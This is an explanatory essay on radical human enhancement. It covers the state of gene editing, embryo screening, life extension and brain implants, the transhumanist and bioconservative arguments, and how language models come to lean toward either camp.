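# Radical Human Enhancement and the Values of Language Models: Transhumanist or Bioconservative?

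## What is radical human enhancement, and why ask where AI models stand on it?

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise a person's physical or mental capacities above what ordinary good health would give. It includes things people already do, such as taking a stimulant to stay alert through a night shift, and things nobody can yet do, such as stopping the body from ageing. Radical enhancement is enhancement that raises a human capacity or the human lifespan far beyond what any human has had.

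People have argued over radical human enhancement for about a century. Supporters, now called transhumanists, think it is permissible and desirable to use technology to overcome basic human limits. Opponents, now called bioconservatives, think people should resist such changes, or limit them tightly, because they threaten something valuable in human life as it is.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned from an enormous body of text that includes arguments from both transhumanists and bioconservatives. Anyone can now ask a model whether it would be good for people to live to 200, or whether parents should be free to choose a cleverer child. The text it learned from contains no agreed answer to these questions, so the model can't simply copy one.

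### Therapy and enhancement

Most discussions start from the therapy-enhancement distinction, the contested line between restoring normal function and exceeding it. Setting a broken leg is therapy, while giving a healthy sprinter a muscle-building drug is enhancement. Law and professional guidance rely heavily on this distinction. In 2017 the US National Academy of Sciences and National Academy of Medicine concluded that doctors might one day be allowed to make heritable changes to human DNA, but only to prevent serious disease. The bioethicist R. Alta Charo, who co-chaired the committee, stated the limit as "No enhancement" in KEDT's *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK* (2017).

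Vaccination shows how hard it can be to separate therapy from enhancement. A vaccine improves a healthy person's body by giving it a defence it did not have before. Most people still count vaccines as medicine, because their purpose is to prevent disease. But age is the largest risk factor for heart disease, dementia and most cancers, so a drug that slowed ageing would also prevent a great deal of disease. Anyone who counts vaccines as therapy because of their purpose needs a further reason to exclude the anti-ageing drug.

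Another difficulty is that the same operation can restore normal function in one patient and exceed it in another. Laser eye surgery reshapes the cornea to correct short sight. This looks like repair, but most patients could already see well with glasses, and some leave with sight sharper than the usual standard of 20/20. Leon Kass, a physician and ethicist who opposes enhancement, concedes that "normal" is hard to define when some people are born deaf and others with perfect pitch. KEDT reported that the academies' committee also acknowledged that an edit meant to prevent muscular dystrophy could in theory make healthy people stronger.

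Even if the boundary of normal function is vague, radical enhancements clearly fall outside it, as a life of 300 years would on any definition. An enhancement is radical because of its size, whatever its method. Coffee before an exam and an imaginary pill that gave its user the best memory in history are both cognitive enhancements, but only the pill would take a person outside the human range. A product can therefore be a very controversial enhancement without being radical, and several products now on sale fit that description.

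### What the four technologies can do in late 2026

Cognitive enhancement, which means improving memory, attention or intelligence, is the oldest of the four and in some ways the least advanced. Caffeine works, and prescription stimulants such as modafinil and methylphenidate (Ritalin) can help healthy people stay awake or concentrate, though their effects are modest and vary from person to person. Manufacturers sell many supplements as "nootropics", substances said to sharpen thinking, often on little evidence. Researchers also stimulate the brain with weak currents or magnetic fields. None of these methods makes a healthy adult much more intelligent. The radical versions remain speculative. They include the exocortex, an external information-processing system that would extend the brain's higher functions, and mind uploading, which would copy a mind from a brain into a computer.

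Life extension has a similar gap between hope and achievement. Sanitation, vaccines and medicine have greatly raised average life expectancy, mainly by helping more people survive to old age, but they have done far less to raise the maximum lifespan. The longest documented life is that of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 aged 122. The transplant drug rapamycin lengthens life in mice by a tenth or more, but no trial has shown that any treatment slows ageing as a whole in people. Advocates of radical life extension hope for periodic repair of the damage that cells and tissues accumulate, which is still only a proposal.

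Most of the recent news is about germline editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants inherit the change. Somatic gene therapy alters cells outside the reproductive system, so the patient's descendants don't inherit the changes. Doctors already use somatic therapies, including two that US regulators approved for sickle cell disease in 2023.

The one notorious attempt to use germline editing for reproduction came in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls from embryos he said he had edited with CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen site. He wanted to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists condemned the work, largely because nobody knew what else the cutting might have done. He was sentenced to three years in prison in 2019 and has since been released. The work is also a borderline case between therapy and enhancement,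 because the edit was supposed to protect healthy children against a future infection. A vaccine does much the same, but the girls could pass the edit on to their own children.

The technical objection to He's method was that CRISPR-Cas9 breaks both strands of the DNA helix, which in embryos can lead to large unintended changes, including the loss of a whole chromosome. A newer method, base editing, changes a single letter of DNA without the double break. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026), a CNN report, describes two studies that tried it on human embryos. Kathy Niakan's team at Cambridge used it to find out what a gene named NANOG does in early development. Dieter Egli's team at Columbia targeted two other genes in newly fertilized eggs, one that regulates cholesterol and one that encodes the fetal form of haemoglobin. *A New Gene Editing Technique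 May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* (Hurt, 2026) reports that Egli's team found that messenger RNA, the usual means of delivering the editor, harmed the embryos. When the team delivered a ready-made protein instead, the embryos survived longer and the researchers detected no chromosomal damage.

Both teams found two remaining faults. Some embryos were mosaics, in which the edit was present in only some cells. In some, the editor had also altered DNA away from its target. Off-target changes matter more in an embryo than in a patient's blood cells because every cell of the future body descends from the embryo. Egli and his colleagues call clinical use "premature".

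Companies have entered the field anyway. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* named three startups that hoped to edit embryos for pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026 after its founders quarreled, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reported that the new company's work is at an early stage. Its scientists extract stem cells from embryos donated by couples with inherited diseases, then test which gene-editing tools might correct the mutation in those cells. US law forbids starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering such an experiment. Tie hopes her data will persuade Congress to lift its restriction. She says her only interest is in healthy children. Fyodor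 Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, told NPR that he does not believe the companies when they say this and thinks their real business is improving babies.

Organisations close to the field have asked for a halt. In May 2025, three bodies representing makers and users of gene and cell therapies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing, in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). They repeated the call that November, this time with the startups in mind, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). In August 2026, Smith and Hunt (2026) argued for a halt again in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, because patients do not need heritable editing, nobody has shown it to be safe, and its ethics and governance remain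 unsettled. Tim Hunt heads the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, so the article was not independent of the earlier calls. The stem-cell biologist Paul Knoepfler separately asked for a temporary moratorium soon after Egli's results appeared, in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026).

Critics see little medical need for embryo editing because couples who carry a harmful mutation can usually have their IVF embryos tested and implant one without it. This objection is the most open to dispute, since some couples still struggle to have a healthy child this way. One couple who gave embryos to Origin, and also invested in it, had gone through repeated rounds of IVF to avoid passing on a hereditary bowel cancer syndrome. They got only one healthy embryo and lost the pregnancy.

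In embryo selection, a laboratory reads the genomes of several embryos produced through IVF, and the parents choose which to implant. The process doesn't change the embryos' DNA. Clinics have long used it to screen for single-gene diseases. The newer practice is polygenic screening, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict traits such as height, the risk of diabetes, or intelligence. Nucleus Genomics, an American company, advertises screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases along with predictions of height and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. In September 2026, Nucleus launched new models that it claimed could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) examined this claim against the company's whitepaper.

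The 14 points are the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Few parents would otherwise pick the worst, so an average embryo is the fairer comparison. Measured that way, the gain is about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population. If siblings' scores correlate at about 0.5, the standard deviation within a family is 15 × √0.5, or roughly 10.6 points. Nucleus says that its score accounts for about 19% of the variance in ability between siblings, which corresponds to a correlation of √0.19, or 0.44. The highest of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain with ten embryos is therefore 1.54 × 0.44 × 10.6, or a little over 7 points.

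The claim is internally consistent, but it depends on the 19% figure. That number comes from the company, rests on a short reasoning test that volunteers took for the UK Biobank, applies to siblings of European ancestry, and includes an upward correction for the test's unreliability. A 2019 study in *Cell* put the gain at about 3 points with ten embryos. Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026) noted the study's caveat that fewer embryos would yield much less, and many couples get only two or three. Even by the company's figures, the score does not explain four fifths of the difference in ability between siblings, so the top-scoring embryo will often not be the one that would have grown into the cleverest child. The advertising industry's watchdog objected to Nucleus's marketing on largely these grounds a week before the launch, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive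 Medicine had concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not use polygenic screening at this time. Britain prohibits selection for such traits, while the United States largely leaves it to the market.

If the claim holds, a gain of seven points would be an enhancement but not a radical one, because a child who scores 107 where a sibling might have scored 100 is well within the ordinary range. A radical gain would require either many rounds of selection or editing very many genes at once, and nobody can do either safely in people.

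The fourth technology is the brain-computer interface, a device that reads from or writes to the brain and links it to a computer. In the mid-2000s, a paralysed man in an American trial moved a cursor using electrodes in his motor cortex. By 2023, a team at Stanford could turn the attempted speech of a woman with motor neurone disease into text at 62 words a minute, a bit under half the pace of conversation. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, implanted its device in a first volunteer in January 2024. The volunteer, who was paralysed below the shoulders, used it to play chess on a laptop, though some of the electrode threads later slipped out of place. These trials aim to restore movement or speech lost to illness or injury, which is therapy. Musk has also spoken of an eventual symbiosis between human brains and artificial intelligence. An implant that made a healthy person think faster or remember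 more than any human ever has would be radical enhancement, but no such implant exists.

### Two camps and where their names come from

The idea of radical enhancement is older than any of these tools. In 1923 the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane predicted that science would transform human biology, and that each advance would at first strike somebody as "indecent and unnatural". The word "transhumanism" appeared in a 1940 paper by the Canadian philosopher William Douw Lighthall, and the biologist Julian Huxley popularized it in a 1957 essay. Huxley used it to mean that humanity as a whole could transcend itself while remaining human.

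Later users of the term wanted more than that. Max More, a philosopher who published his *Principles of Extropy* in 1990, defined transhumanism as a class of philosophies that seek to guide people towards a "posthuman condition", in which their capacities would exceed those of anyone alive today. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which adopted a Transhumanist Declaration in 2002 and renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008. Members of the movement have quarrelled, notably libertarians with those who wanted equal access to enhancement across classes and countries.

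"Bioconservative" is a newer term. It came into use in the early 2000s, chiefly among writers who disagreed with the people they were describing, and few of those people chose it for themselves. Bostrom's list of bioconservatives in a 2005 essay on posthuman dignity included Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics, and Bill McKibben, an environmental writer.

That mixture is typical of bioconservatives. Some are religious conservatives who see human life as a gift with a given form. Others are critics on the left who expect the rich to buy biological advantages for their children, or environmentalists who distrust the engineering of living things. In *‘Clamour to tinker with human germline must be resisted’*, for example, the Christian Institute passed on to its conservative Christian readers a warning from the left-leaning *Guardian* against lifting the ban on gene-edited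 humans. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American watchdog group that opposes heritable editing, talks about social justice and rarely mentions God. A writer's politics are therefore a poor guide to their position on enhancement, and a model's general political slant need not predict its position either.

People can also oppose a particular technology without being bioconservatives. The organizations that called for the ten-year moratorium promote gene editing in patients, and much of their argument is about risks that better tools might remove. A committed transhumanist could sign a similar statement for safety reasons alone.

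Undark described a meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley in June 2025, where supporters of enhancement discussed sparing children from disease and also engineering smarter and stronger children. It took place at Lighthaven, a base for the "rationalist" community that grew up around the online forum LessWrong. The forum's other main subject is artificial intelligence and its dangers, so some people write at length about both the future of AI and improving human beings. They publish much of this writing on the open web, from which developers collect training text.

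### How a language model comes to have values

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers with no useful content. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each word in a vast amount of text from the words before it (strictly, each token, which may be a piece of a word). The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. This penalty is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows large as *p* approaches 0. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the penalty. After trillions of words, the model can continue almost any text plausibly.

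A language model picks up opinions as a by-product of learning to predict text. Suppose a passage breaks off after "A life without death would be a life without". The next word might well be "meaning" in an essay by Kass, but it is more likely to be "fear" in a transhumanist manifesto. A model that predicts both well must have learned how each kind of author argues. The base model that pretraining produces can therefore write for either side, and which side it takes depends heavily on the text it is continuing. When nothing in the prompt points either way, it may still favor one camp's conclusions if they appear more often in the training text, or in contexts that resemble a plain question.

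Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on sample conversations that show the kind of answer they want. They also collect ratings, usually from people who pick the better of two answers, and adjust the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. Some developers also write down principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution, and train the model to follow them. This material can affect what the model writes about enhancement without mentioning the subject. If raters prefer cautious, balanced replies, the model could learn to set out both sides of any controversy. A principle of respect for personal choice could make its answers more permissive about brain implants, and a principle about avoiding irreversible harm could make them more restrictive about embryos.

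Here, "learned values" means the evaluative tendencies a model acquires in training, as far as anyone can infer them from its answers and choices. The term leaves open whether the model believes or cares about anything. A lean is a model's tendency to favour one side's conclusions across many questions, wordings and samples. A single reply does not establish a lean, because the model may answer differently when somebody rephrases the question or asks it again.

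Language models have trained on a great deal of writing about enhancement, and its authors disagree, sometimes bitterly. Which side do the models favour, and why? A preference could come from the balance of views in the pretraining text, from what developers did afterwards, or from something else.

To tell a transhumanist from a bioconservative, one has to assume that the technology is safe, affordable and freely chosen, and then ask whether it would be good to use it to make people live longer, or think better, than any human being ever has. Asking "Should clinics implant gene-edited embryos this year?" will not distinguish them, because a transhumanist who knows that gene editing can produce mosaic embryos can say no as firmly as Kass would.

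## Why do transhumanists favour radical enhancement?

Transhumanists usually begin with judgements that almost everyone shares, such as that lead in a town's water is bad partly because it makes people less intelligent, and that the death of a healthy woman of thirty is a tragedy. They then argue that the reasons behind these judgements still apply beyond the levels of intelligence and the lifespans that people happen to have now. Their opponents mostly accept the judgements but dispute that the reasons extend this far.

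### Intelligence and the reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suppose that a safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence exists. They ask only whether the long-term consequences would be good on balance, and leave open whether enhancement might be wrong for other reasons. Nobody can calculate what would happen to a society if everyone became cleverer, so people have to rely partly on intuition. Bostrom and Ord suspect that status quo bias, a preference for the present state because it is the present state, distorts those intuitions.

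Bostrom and Ord draw part of their evidence from a survey of electricity customers in California. Researchers offered the same six combinations of reliability and price to two groups, one of which had a much more reliable supply than the other. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with the unreliable supply, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% chose the other group's more reliable service. Bostrom and Ord grant that any single result of this kind has other possible explanations, but they rely on the large number of experiments that point the same way.

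The reversal test is their check for this bias. Suppose someone thinks that raising intelligence would do more harm than good, perhaps because cleverer people would get bored more easily or invent worse weapons. Ask that person whether it would be good to lower intelligence a little. Almost everyone says no. The person must then believe that human intelligence happens to be at a level where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Mathematicians call such a point a local optimum. In steps, the argument is:

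1. If the present level of intelligence is not a local optimum, a small change in one direction or the other would improve matters.
2. A small decrease would not improve matters.
3. Nobody has given a good reason to think that the present level is a local optimum.
4. So a small increase would probably improve matters.

V(x) is the value of the consequences when average intelligence is x, and x₀ is today's average. The opponent must hold that V(x₀ − h) and V(x₀ + h) are both lower than V(x₀) for a small change h. On a smooth curve this happens only at a peak, and most points on most curves are not peaks. It would be a coincidence if today's average were at a peak, unless something had put it there.

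Evolution is the most obvious reason to think that human intelligence is already near its best level. Natural selection has probably brought the human heart close to the best size for the body, because people with badly proportioned hearts died young. Bostrom and Ord doubt that the same holds for intelligence, because abstract reasoning is more useful in a modern city than it was on the savanna. A larger brain also needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, but these drawbacks matter less now that food is plentiful and surgeons can perform caesareans. Evolution may never have produced some useful combinations of genes. It also favours traits that leave more descendants, which are not always the traits that make people's lives go well. These replies are convincing, though a particular drug or genetic edit could still raise intelligence while doing hidden harm. That is a doubt about the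 method, which Bostrom and Ord assume is safe.

Transition costs are a different kind of reason for keeping things as they are. The United States might reasonably keep its own measures, even though the metric system is better, because switching would be expensive. If everyone became cleverer, schools would need new curricula, and some parents would struggle to raise children much brighter than themselves. Bostrom and Ord reply that society would face these difficulties only once, while the benefits would be permanent. They accept that transition costs can sometimes outweigh the benefits. If a treatment made everyone four inches taller, for example, people would need new clothes, cars and doorways and would get little in return.

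Much of what intelligence gives people does not depend on outdoing anyone, so they would benefit even if everyone became cleverer. A population that understood medicine better would find more cures, and a patient benefits from a cure whether or not other patients get it too. Some critics deny that there would be benefits to set against the costs, because if all children became equally clever, none would gain an advantage over the others. This objection applies to benefits like the prestige of an Oxford degree, which would disappear if everyone had one. As Bostrom and Ord point out, few people object to education on the ground that everyone might receive it.

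Their second version, the double reversal test, takes account of transition costs and risk together. In this scenario, a poison that nobody can remove has entered the water supply and will cause mild brain damage in the whole population. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and it seems clear that people should take it. Many years later the poison begins to disappear. As people's brains recover, the therapy will leave them cleverer than before the disaster. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to put fresh poison in the water to keep people's intelligence where it is.

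Suppose average ability was 100 before the disaster, and that the poison lowers it by 10 points while the therapy raises it by 10. The average stays at 100 as long as the poison lasts and then rises to 110. Anyone who would leave the water alone has apparently judged that 110 is better than 100, even allowing for new curricula and unforeseen trouble, because a rise of that size brings both however it comes about. The same person should favour the therapy in a world that never had the poison, where it would also raise the average from 100 to 110.

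But someone could refuse to poison the water without thinking that 110 is better than 100, because poisoning a population is a grave wrong whatever it does to average intelligence. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the two situations may differ in this respect, because one involves acting and the other letting something happen, and they limit their conclusion to consequences. A small change to the story removes most of the difficulty. Suppose the therapy wore off every year unless people renewed it. Once the poison had gone, they could return to 100 by not renewing the therapy, and nobody would have to poison anyone. Most people would probably keep renewing it.

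It is less clear how much this proves about radical enhancement. Clarke (2016) argues that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord missed, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that the test gives a less definite verdict when the change is very large. For example, human intelligence could be a little below the best level, in which case a modest increase would help but an enormous one would overshoot.

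In another footnote they describe how small changes could add up to a large one, through a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and then a recovery that leaves people a little cleverer, until average ability is far above today's. An opponent who cannot say at which stage people should have refused the therapy, or kept the poison, has trouble objecting to the result. But the argument relies on a fresh judgement at every stage, and the later judgements concern societies of people much cleverer than anyone now alive. Our sense of what would be absurd is a reasonable guide to the first few stages but a poor one by the fiftieth. The reversal test therefore makes a strong case for modest enhancement and a weaker one for the radical kind. The basic version needs only two questions, so anyone can put it to a language model as easily as to a person.

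### Ageing and the dragon

Bostrom (2005) makes a well-known argument for radical life extension through a story, *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant*. A huge dragon on another planet demands ten thousand people to eat every evening, and the number eventually rises to a hundred thousand. The people sent to it are always old, though they are as healthy as the young. Every attempt to kill the dragon has failed, so the king builds a railway to deliver the victims efficiently. Learned men explain that being eaten is part of what it means to be human.

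Then scientists work out that a missile could pierce the dragon's scales. At a public hearing, the king's adviser on morality says that the finitude of life is a blessing, in phrases that Bostrom took mostly word for word from Leon Kass. A small boy says he wants his grandmother back. The crowd sides with the boy, and twelve years later the missile kills the dragon. The king's joy doesn't last, because he realises they could have started years earlier and saved millions of people.

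The dragon stands for ageing, and Bostrom states the argument himself at the end of the story:

1. The people in the fable have compelling moral reasons to get rid of the dragon.
2. Our situation with regard to ageing is closely analogous to theirs, and the same in its ethical structure.
3. So we have compelling moral reasons to get rid of ageing.

The second premise depends on the idea that death from ageing is bad for the same reasons as early death. When a woman dies at thirty, she loses decades she would have enjoyed, and the people who love her lose her. When a man dies at ninety, most people are less shocked, partly because he had few healthy years left. But if medicine could keep him as fit as he was at thirty, dying at ninety would also deprive him of decades he would have enjoyed. His age alone is no reason to think the loss would matter less to him.

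Bostrom thinks the aim should be to extend the period of good health as far as possible, since extra years of sickness and weakness would be pointless. He also thinks the task is urgent. He estimates that ageing kills about 70 people every minute, or roughly 100,000 a day, the same number that the dragon in his fable was eating by the end. At that rate, delaying a cure by one year would lead to about 37 million more deaths.

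The analogy is weakest on what happens after the dragon dies. A dragon is an outside predator, so killing it leaves the rest of society much as it was. Ending ageing would change society more, because ageing also removes people from power and makes room for the next generation. If nobody aged, the same judges, landlords and dictators might keep their positions for centuries, and people could have very few children if the population were to stay stable. The king's advisers in the fable do warn about social effects, but their main example is that the dragon's administrators would lose their jobs. The story therefore does not present doubts about very long lives in their strongest form.

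Bostrom replies that societies exist for the benefit of people, and that saving people's lives generally benefits them. He suggests that people could address overpopulation by having children later and less often, using resources more efficiently, or eventually settling in space, but he leaves the details to those who will face the problem.

The reversal test gives him a better reply. If the turnover of generations justifies so many deaths, perhaps people should die sooner to speed it up. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the President's Council on Bioethics under Kass wondered whether longevity had already increased too much, then said that it would not favour shortening the average lifespan. Bostrom and Ord complain that the council dropped the subject there. They argue that if both shorter and longer maximum lifespans would be worse than the present one, the council owed its readers an explanation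 of why the present one is right.

Anyone who would not cut human lives to sixty years for the sake of turnover has some reason to welcome lives of a hundred and ten. It is harder to say whether lives of a thousand years would also be an improvement, since they would affect power and family life much more. But opponents would still have to show that these effects were bad enough to justify earlier deaths, and that less drastic remedies, such as term limits, could not deal with them.

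### Choosing and editing embryos

The best-supported argument for germline editing is that it could prevent disease. In *The Ethics of Germline Gene Editing*, Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu (2016) start from the premise that people now alive have moral reasons to prevent disease in future people, and add that editing, once it is acceptably safe, could prevent some diseases that nothing else can. They conclude that governments should allow and help fund research on germline editing.

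Critics dispute the second premise, because couples can already test their IVF embryos and implant a healthy one. Gyngell and colleagues answer that about 19% of women who undergo IVF produce only one viable embryo, which leaves no other to choose. If both parents carry the gene for cystic fibrosis, that embryo has a one in four chance of developing the disease. Some people with Huntington's disease carry two copies of the harmful gene, so every child they conceive will inherit it. Even when selection succeeds, the child can still be a carrier of a recessive disease, with a raised risk of having affected children.

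Gyngell and colleagues also look at common illnesses such as diabetes and heart disease, where many genes each have a small effect. To have a good chance of finding one embryo with the desired version of 20 genes, a couple would need about 10,000 embryos, while routine IVF rarely produces more than ten. Scientists had already made more than 60 gene edits at once in animal embryos. Gyngell and colleagues still call using gene editing this way highly speculative, and later research supports their caution. The human embryo studies of 2026 found unwanted changes even when researchers tried to alter only one or two genes.

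Transhumanists argue that editing embryos has another advantage over selecting them. When parents select a healthy embryo, a different child is born, so no one is spared a disease they would have had. If a doctor instead edits an embryo that the parents would have implanted anyway, the same child is born without the disease and benefits much as they would from a cure.

Part of this case already goes beyond therapy. Gyngell and colleagues imagine edits that make the immune system better at destroying cancer cells, or that give everyone born in a region resistance to Ebola. Most people lack such defences, so the edits would enhance healthy children to prevent disease, as a vaccine does. The argument does not cover raising intelligence, because having an average memory is not a disease. Gyngell and colleagues doubt that anyone has shown that kind of enhancement to be wrong, but they assume it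 is for the sake of argument. They reply that regulators could allow editing for disease and forbid the rest.

They conceded that if enhancement posed a very significant moral risk, and regulation could not prevent it, there might be a reason not to develop clinical editing at all. They thought this unlikely because regulation had kept embryo testing to medical uses. That is no longer true in the United States, where companies now sell embryo screening for intelligence, though Britain still forbids it.

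Savulescu had made a broader argument in 2001 that does cover intelligence. His principle of procreative beneficence holds that couples who could have any of several children should use what they know to choose the one whose life is likely to go best, or one of the best if several are equal. Parents want to avoid disease because they care how their child's life will go. Memory and self-control affect that too, so parents have the same kind of reason to select for a good memory as to select against an illness. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the distinction between therapy and enhancement, because both matter only through their effect on well-being.

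When parents choose among a few of their own embryos, the principle can lead only to ordinary enhancement, because even the best embryo will fall within the human range. If gene editing could safely produce a child with a better memory than anyone has ever had, the same reasoning would support choosing that child, provided the memory led to a better life.

In *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, Sparrow (2007) accuses Savulescu of confusing reasons with obligations. Everyone agrees that parents have a reason to want what is good for their child, but they don't necessarily do wrong by choosing less than the best. Nobody blames parents for keeping some of their income, or for failing to teach their children English, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. If parents have no duty to give the best possible life to a child who already exists, it is hard to see why they should have one when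 choosing which child to create.

Savulescu and his fellow philosopher Guy Kahane later described the principle in more modest terms. *The moral obligation to create children* (Savulescu and Kahane, 2009) says that it gives parents a "significant moral reason" to select for well-being. *Understanding procreative beneficence*, also by Savulescu and Kahane, compares it to the claim that people should give their child the best education, which other considerations can outweigh. This answers Sparrow's complaint that the principle demands too much, and it also means that parents who would rather leave the matter to chance may sometimes be entitled to do so.

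Disabled people and their allies have a different objection. Deaf couples sometimes want a deaf child, who will share their language and community. Under Savulescu's principle, they should choose a hearing embryo if they have one, unless the deaf child could expect just as good a life. Many critics think this expresses the view that deaf lives are worse and overlooks how much of the hardship comes from a society built for people who hear. Savulescu and Kahane reply by redefining a disability as a trait that tends to make a person's life go worse in that person's circumstances, whether or not the trait departs from the normal. Deafness might then be a serious disadvantage in one setting and a slight one in another. Because this definition gives the normal no special standing, it also supports enhancement.

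Taking circumstances into account creates another problem. In a racist or sexist society, a child may have a better life if it belongs to the favoured race or sex. Sparrow points out that the principle would then imply that parents should select for those traits, which would make them complicit in the injustice. He says Savulescu appears to concede this. Parents could sensibly refuse on the ground that fairness outweighs their child's advantage, but this shows that concern for the child's well-being alone can't settle these choices.

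The principle also requires some idea of what the best life is, which Savulescu and Kahane consider one of the two best objections to their view. Sparrow points out that if a good life is a pleasant one, parents with sufficiently advanced technology should engineer children to live in permanent ecstasy. If it consists in getting what one wants, they should select children with little curiosity or ambition, who will be easy to satisfy. Few parents would accept what either of these simple theories implies. The other objection Savulescu and Kahane list is that selection benefits no particular person, since a different choice would have produced a different child. Editing can avoid this difficulty when the same embryo would have been born anyway.

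Sparrow's most serious charge is that the principle has much in common with the eugenics of the 1930s. Governments then sterilised people they considered unfit, and transhumanists usually reply that this was wrong because it was coercive. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) calls those programmes thoroughly discredited and argues that families should make their own choices rather than have a single solution imposed on them. Savulescu also thinks the law should let parents depart from the principle. Sparrow accepts that this is consistent, since people can have a right to do what is morally wrong. But he argues that if there is a best kind of child and everyone has a duty to choose it, all parents who did their duty would choose the same kind.

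The charge is strong if parents are said to have a duty to have the best child, but much weaker if they are said only to have a reason to, which they may weigh with other reasons. Transhumanists can accept the weaker claim, because they need to show only that enhancing children is permissible and often desirable, which does not imply that parents who decline have done anything wrong. Public pressure could still push families towards the same choices without any law, particularly if schools and employers came to expect enhancement.

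### Merging with machines

The case for joining brains to computers often has little to do with making life better. Elon Musk has argued since before Neuralink implanted its first device that people will need to merge with artificial intelligence or become irrelevant. Sam Altman, who now leads OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that a merger was probably the best outcome people could hope for. The argument has roughly these steps:

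1. Artificial intelligence will come to exceed unaided human intelligence in almost every respect.
2. People who are far less capable than the machines around them will lose control of their future.
3. A fast enough link between brain and computer would let people share in the machines' abilities.
4. So people should develop such a link and use it.

Musk mostly emphasises speed. A person can take in a great deal of information at a glance but can send it out only by speaking, typing or moving. An implant that read intentions directly could remove this bottleneck, but none has done so yet. Even the Stanford implant that turned attempted speech into text was slower than ordinary conversation.

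Even a perfect connection to a machine would not make the brain think faster. If the machine were much more capable than the person, it would do most of the thinking, and waiting for the person's approval would slow it down. A rival machine with no human partner would then have an advantage. If the connected machine stopped waiting, the person would still be connected to it but would not control it, which is what merging was supposed to prevent.

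Musk answers with an analogy to the brain. The cortex, which handles reasoning, is far more sophisticated than the older structures involved in hunger, fear and desire, yet people use much of their reasoning to get what they want. A digital layer might serve the whole person in the same way. The comparison is suggestive, but the cortex and the older structures evolved together in one body, and neither can survive without the other. An AI system that a company had trained separately would not share that history, and connecting it to the brain would not be enough to make it serve its user.

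This argument is unusual because even someone who dislikes enhancement could accept it. They might think that merging with a machine would be a loss and still prefer it to being powerless. The second premise also supports other responses, such as slowing the development of artificial intelligence. A successful merger would create its own danger, since a few people might become powerful enough to dominate everyone else. In the dignity paper, Bostrom says that someone who wants to create, or become, a being capable of taking over the planet would have an obligation to make sure the being had humane inclinations.

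### Humanism without an upper limit

*A history of transhumanist thought* traces the movement to rational humanism, the outlook of Enlightenment thinkers who relied on science and critical reason instead of revelation. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet wondered whether medicine might advance until people died only from extraordinary accidents.

Some transhumanists think their view is humanism without an upper limit. Humanists hold that life and health are good, and they want doctors to save a patient of forty or eighty. Transhumanists apply the same rule to a patient of two hundred. They see no reason why the patient's age or the newness of the treatment should matter. On this account, bioconservatives need a special principle to explain why longer life is good up to some age and bad after it.

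It would be unfair to demand the exact age at which further life stops being valuable. Some men are tall even though nobody can name the exact height at which a man becomes tall, and the value of further life might fade just as gradually. It is also risky to apply a rule tested on lives of up to 122 years to lives of ten thousand, and the appeal to simplicity does little to reduce that risk.

Transhumanists can defend life extension one decision at a time, without settling today whether anyone should live for ten thousand years. A healthy woman of 150 could decide whether she wanted another ten years, and decide again at 160. If life had become tedious, she could refuse further treatment. Opponents who want to forbid the treatment have to explain why she should die when she would rather live. This argument relies more on her freedom to choose than on speculation about the distant future.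 It leaves out how her choice would affect other people, which a defender of radical life extension still has to consider.

It also leaves open what she might become. Someone who improved her mind and body for centuries might end up so different from present humans that the word "human" no longer fitted her. Kass fears that people who tried to become more than human would degrade themselves. In his defence of posthuman dignity, Bostrom replies by distinguishing dignity as a moral status that entitles someone to basic respect from dignity as excellence of character and conduct.

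If dignity means excellence, people already have it in very different degrees, and posthumans could have more of it than anyone alive today. Kass cites *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a contented, drugged and obedient society, as a warning of where biotechnology leads. Bostrom points out that Huxley's rulers deliberately stunt most of the population's minds. The novel's citizens are less capable than people today, so they are a poor example of what would happen to people who became more capable. He admits that some people might use enhancement to degrade themselves, but he prefers education and persuasion to a ban.

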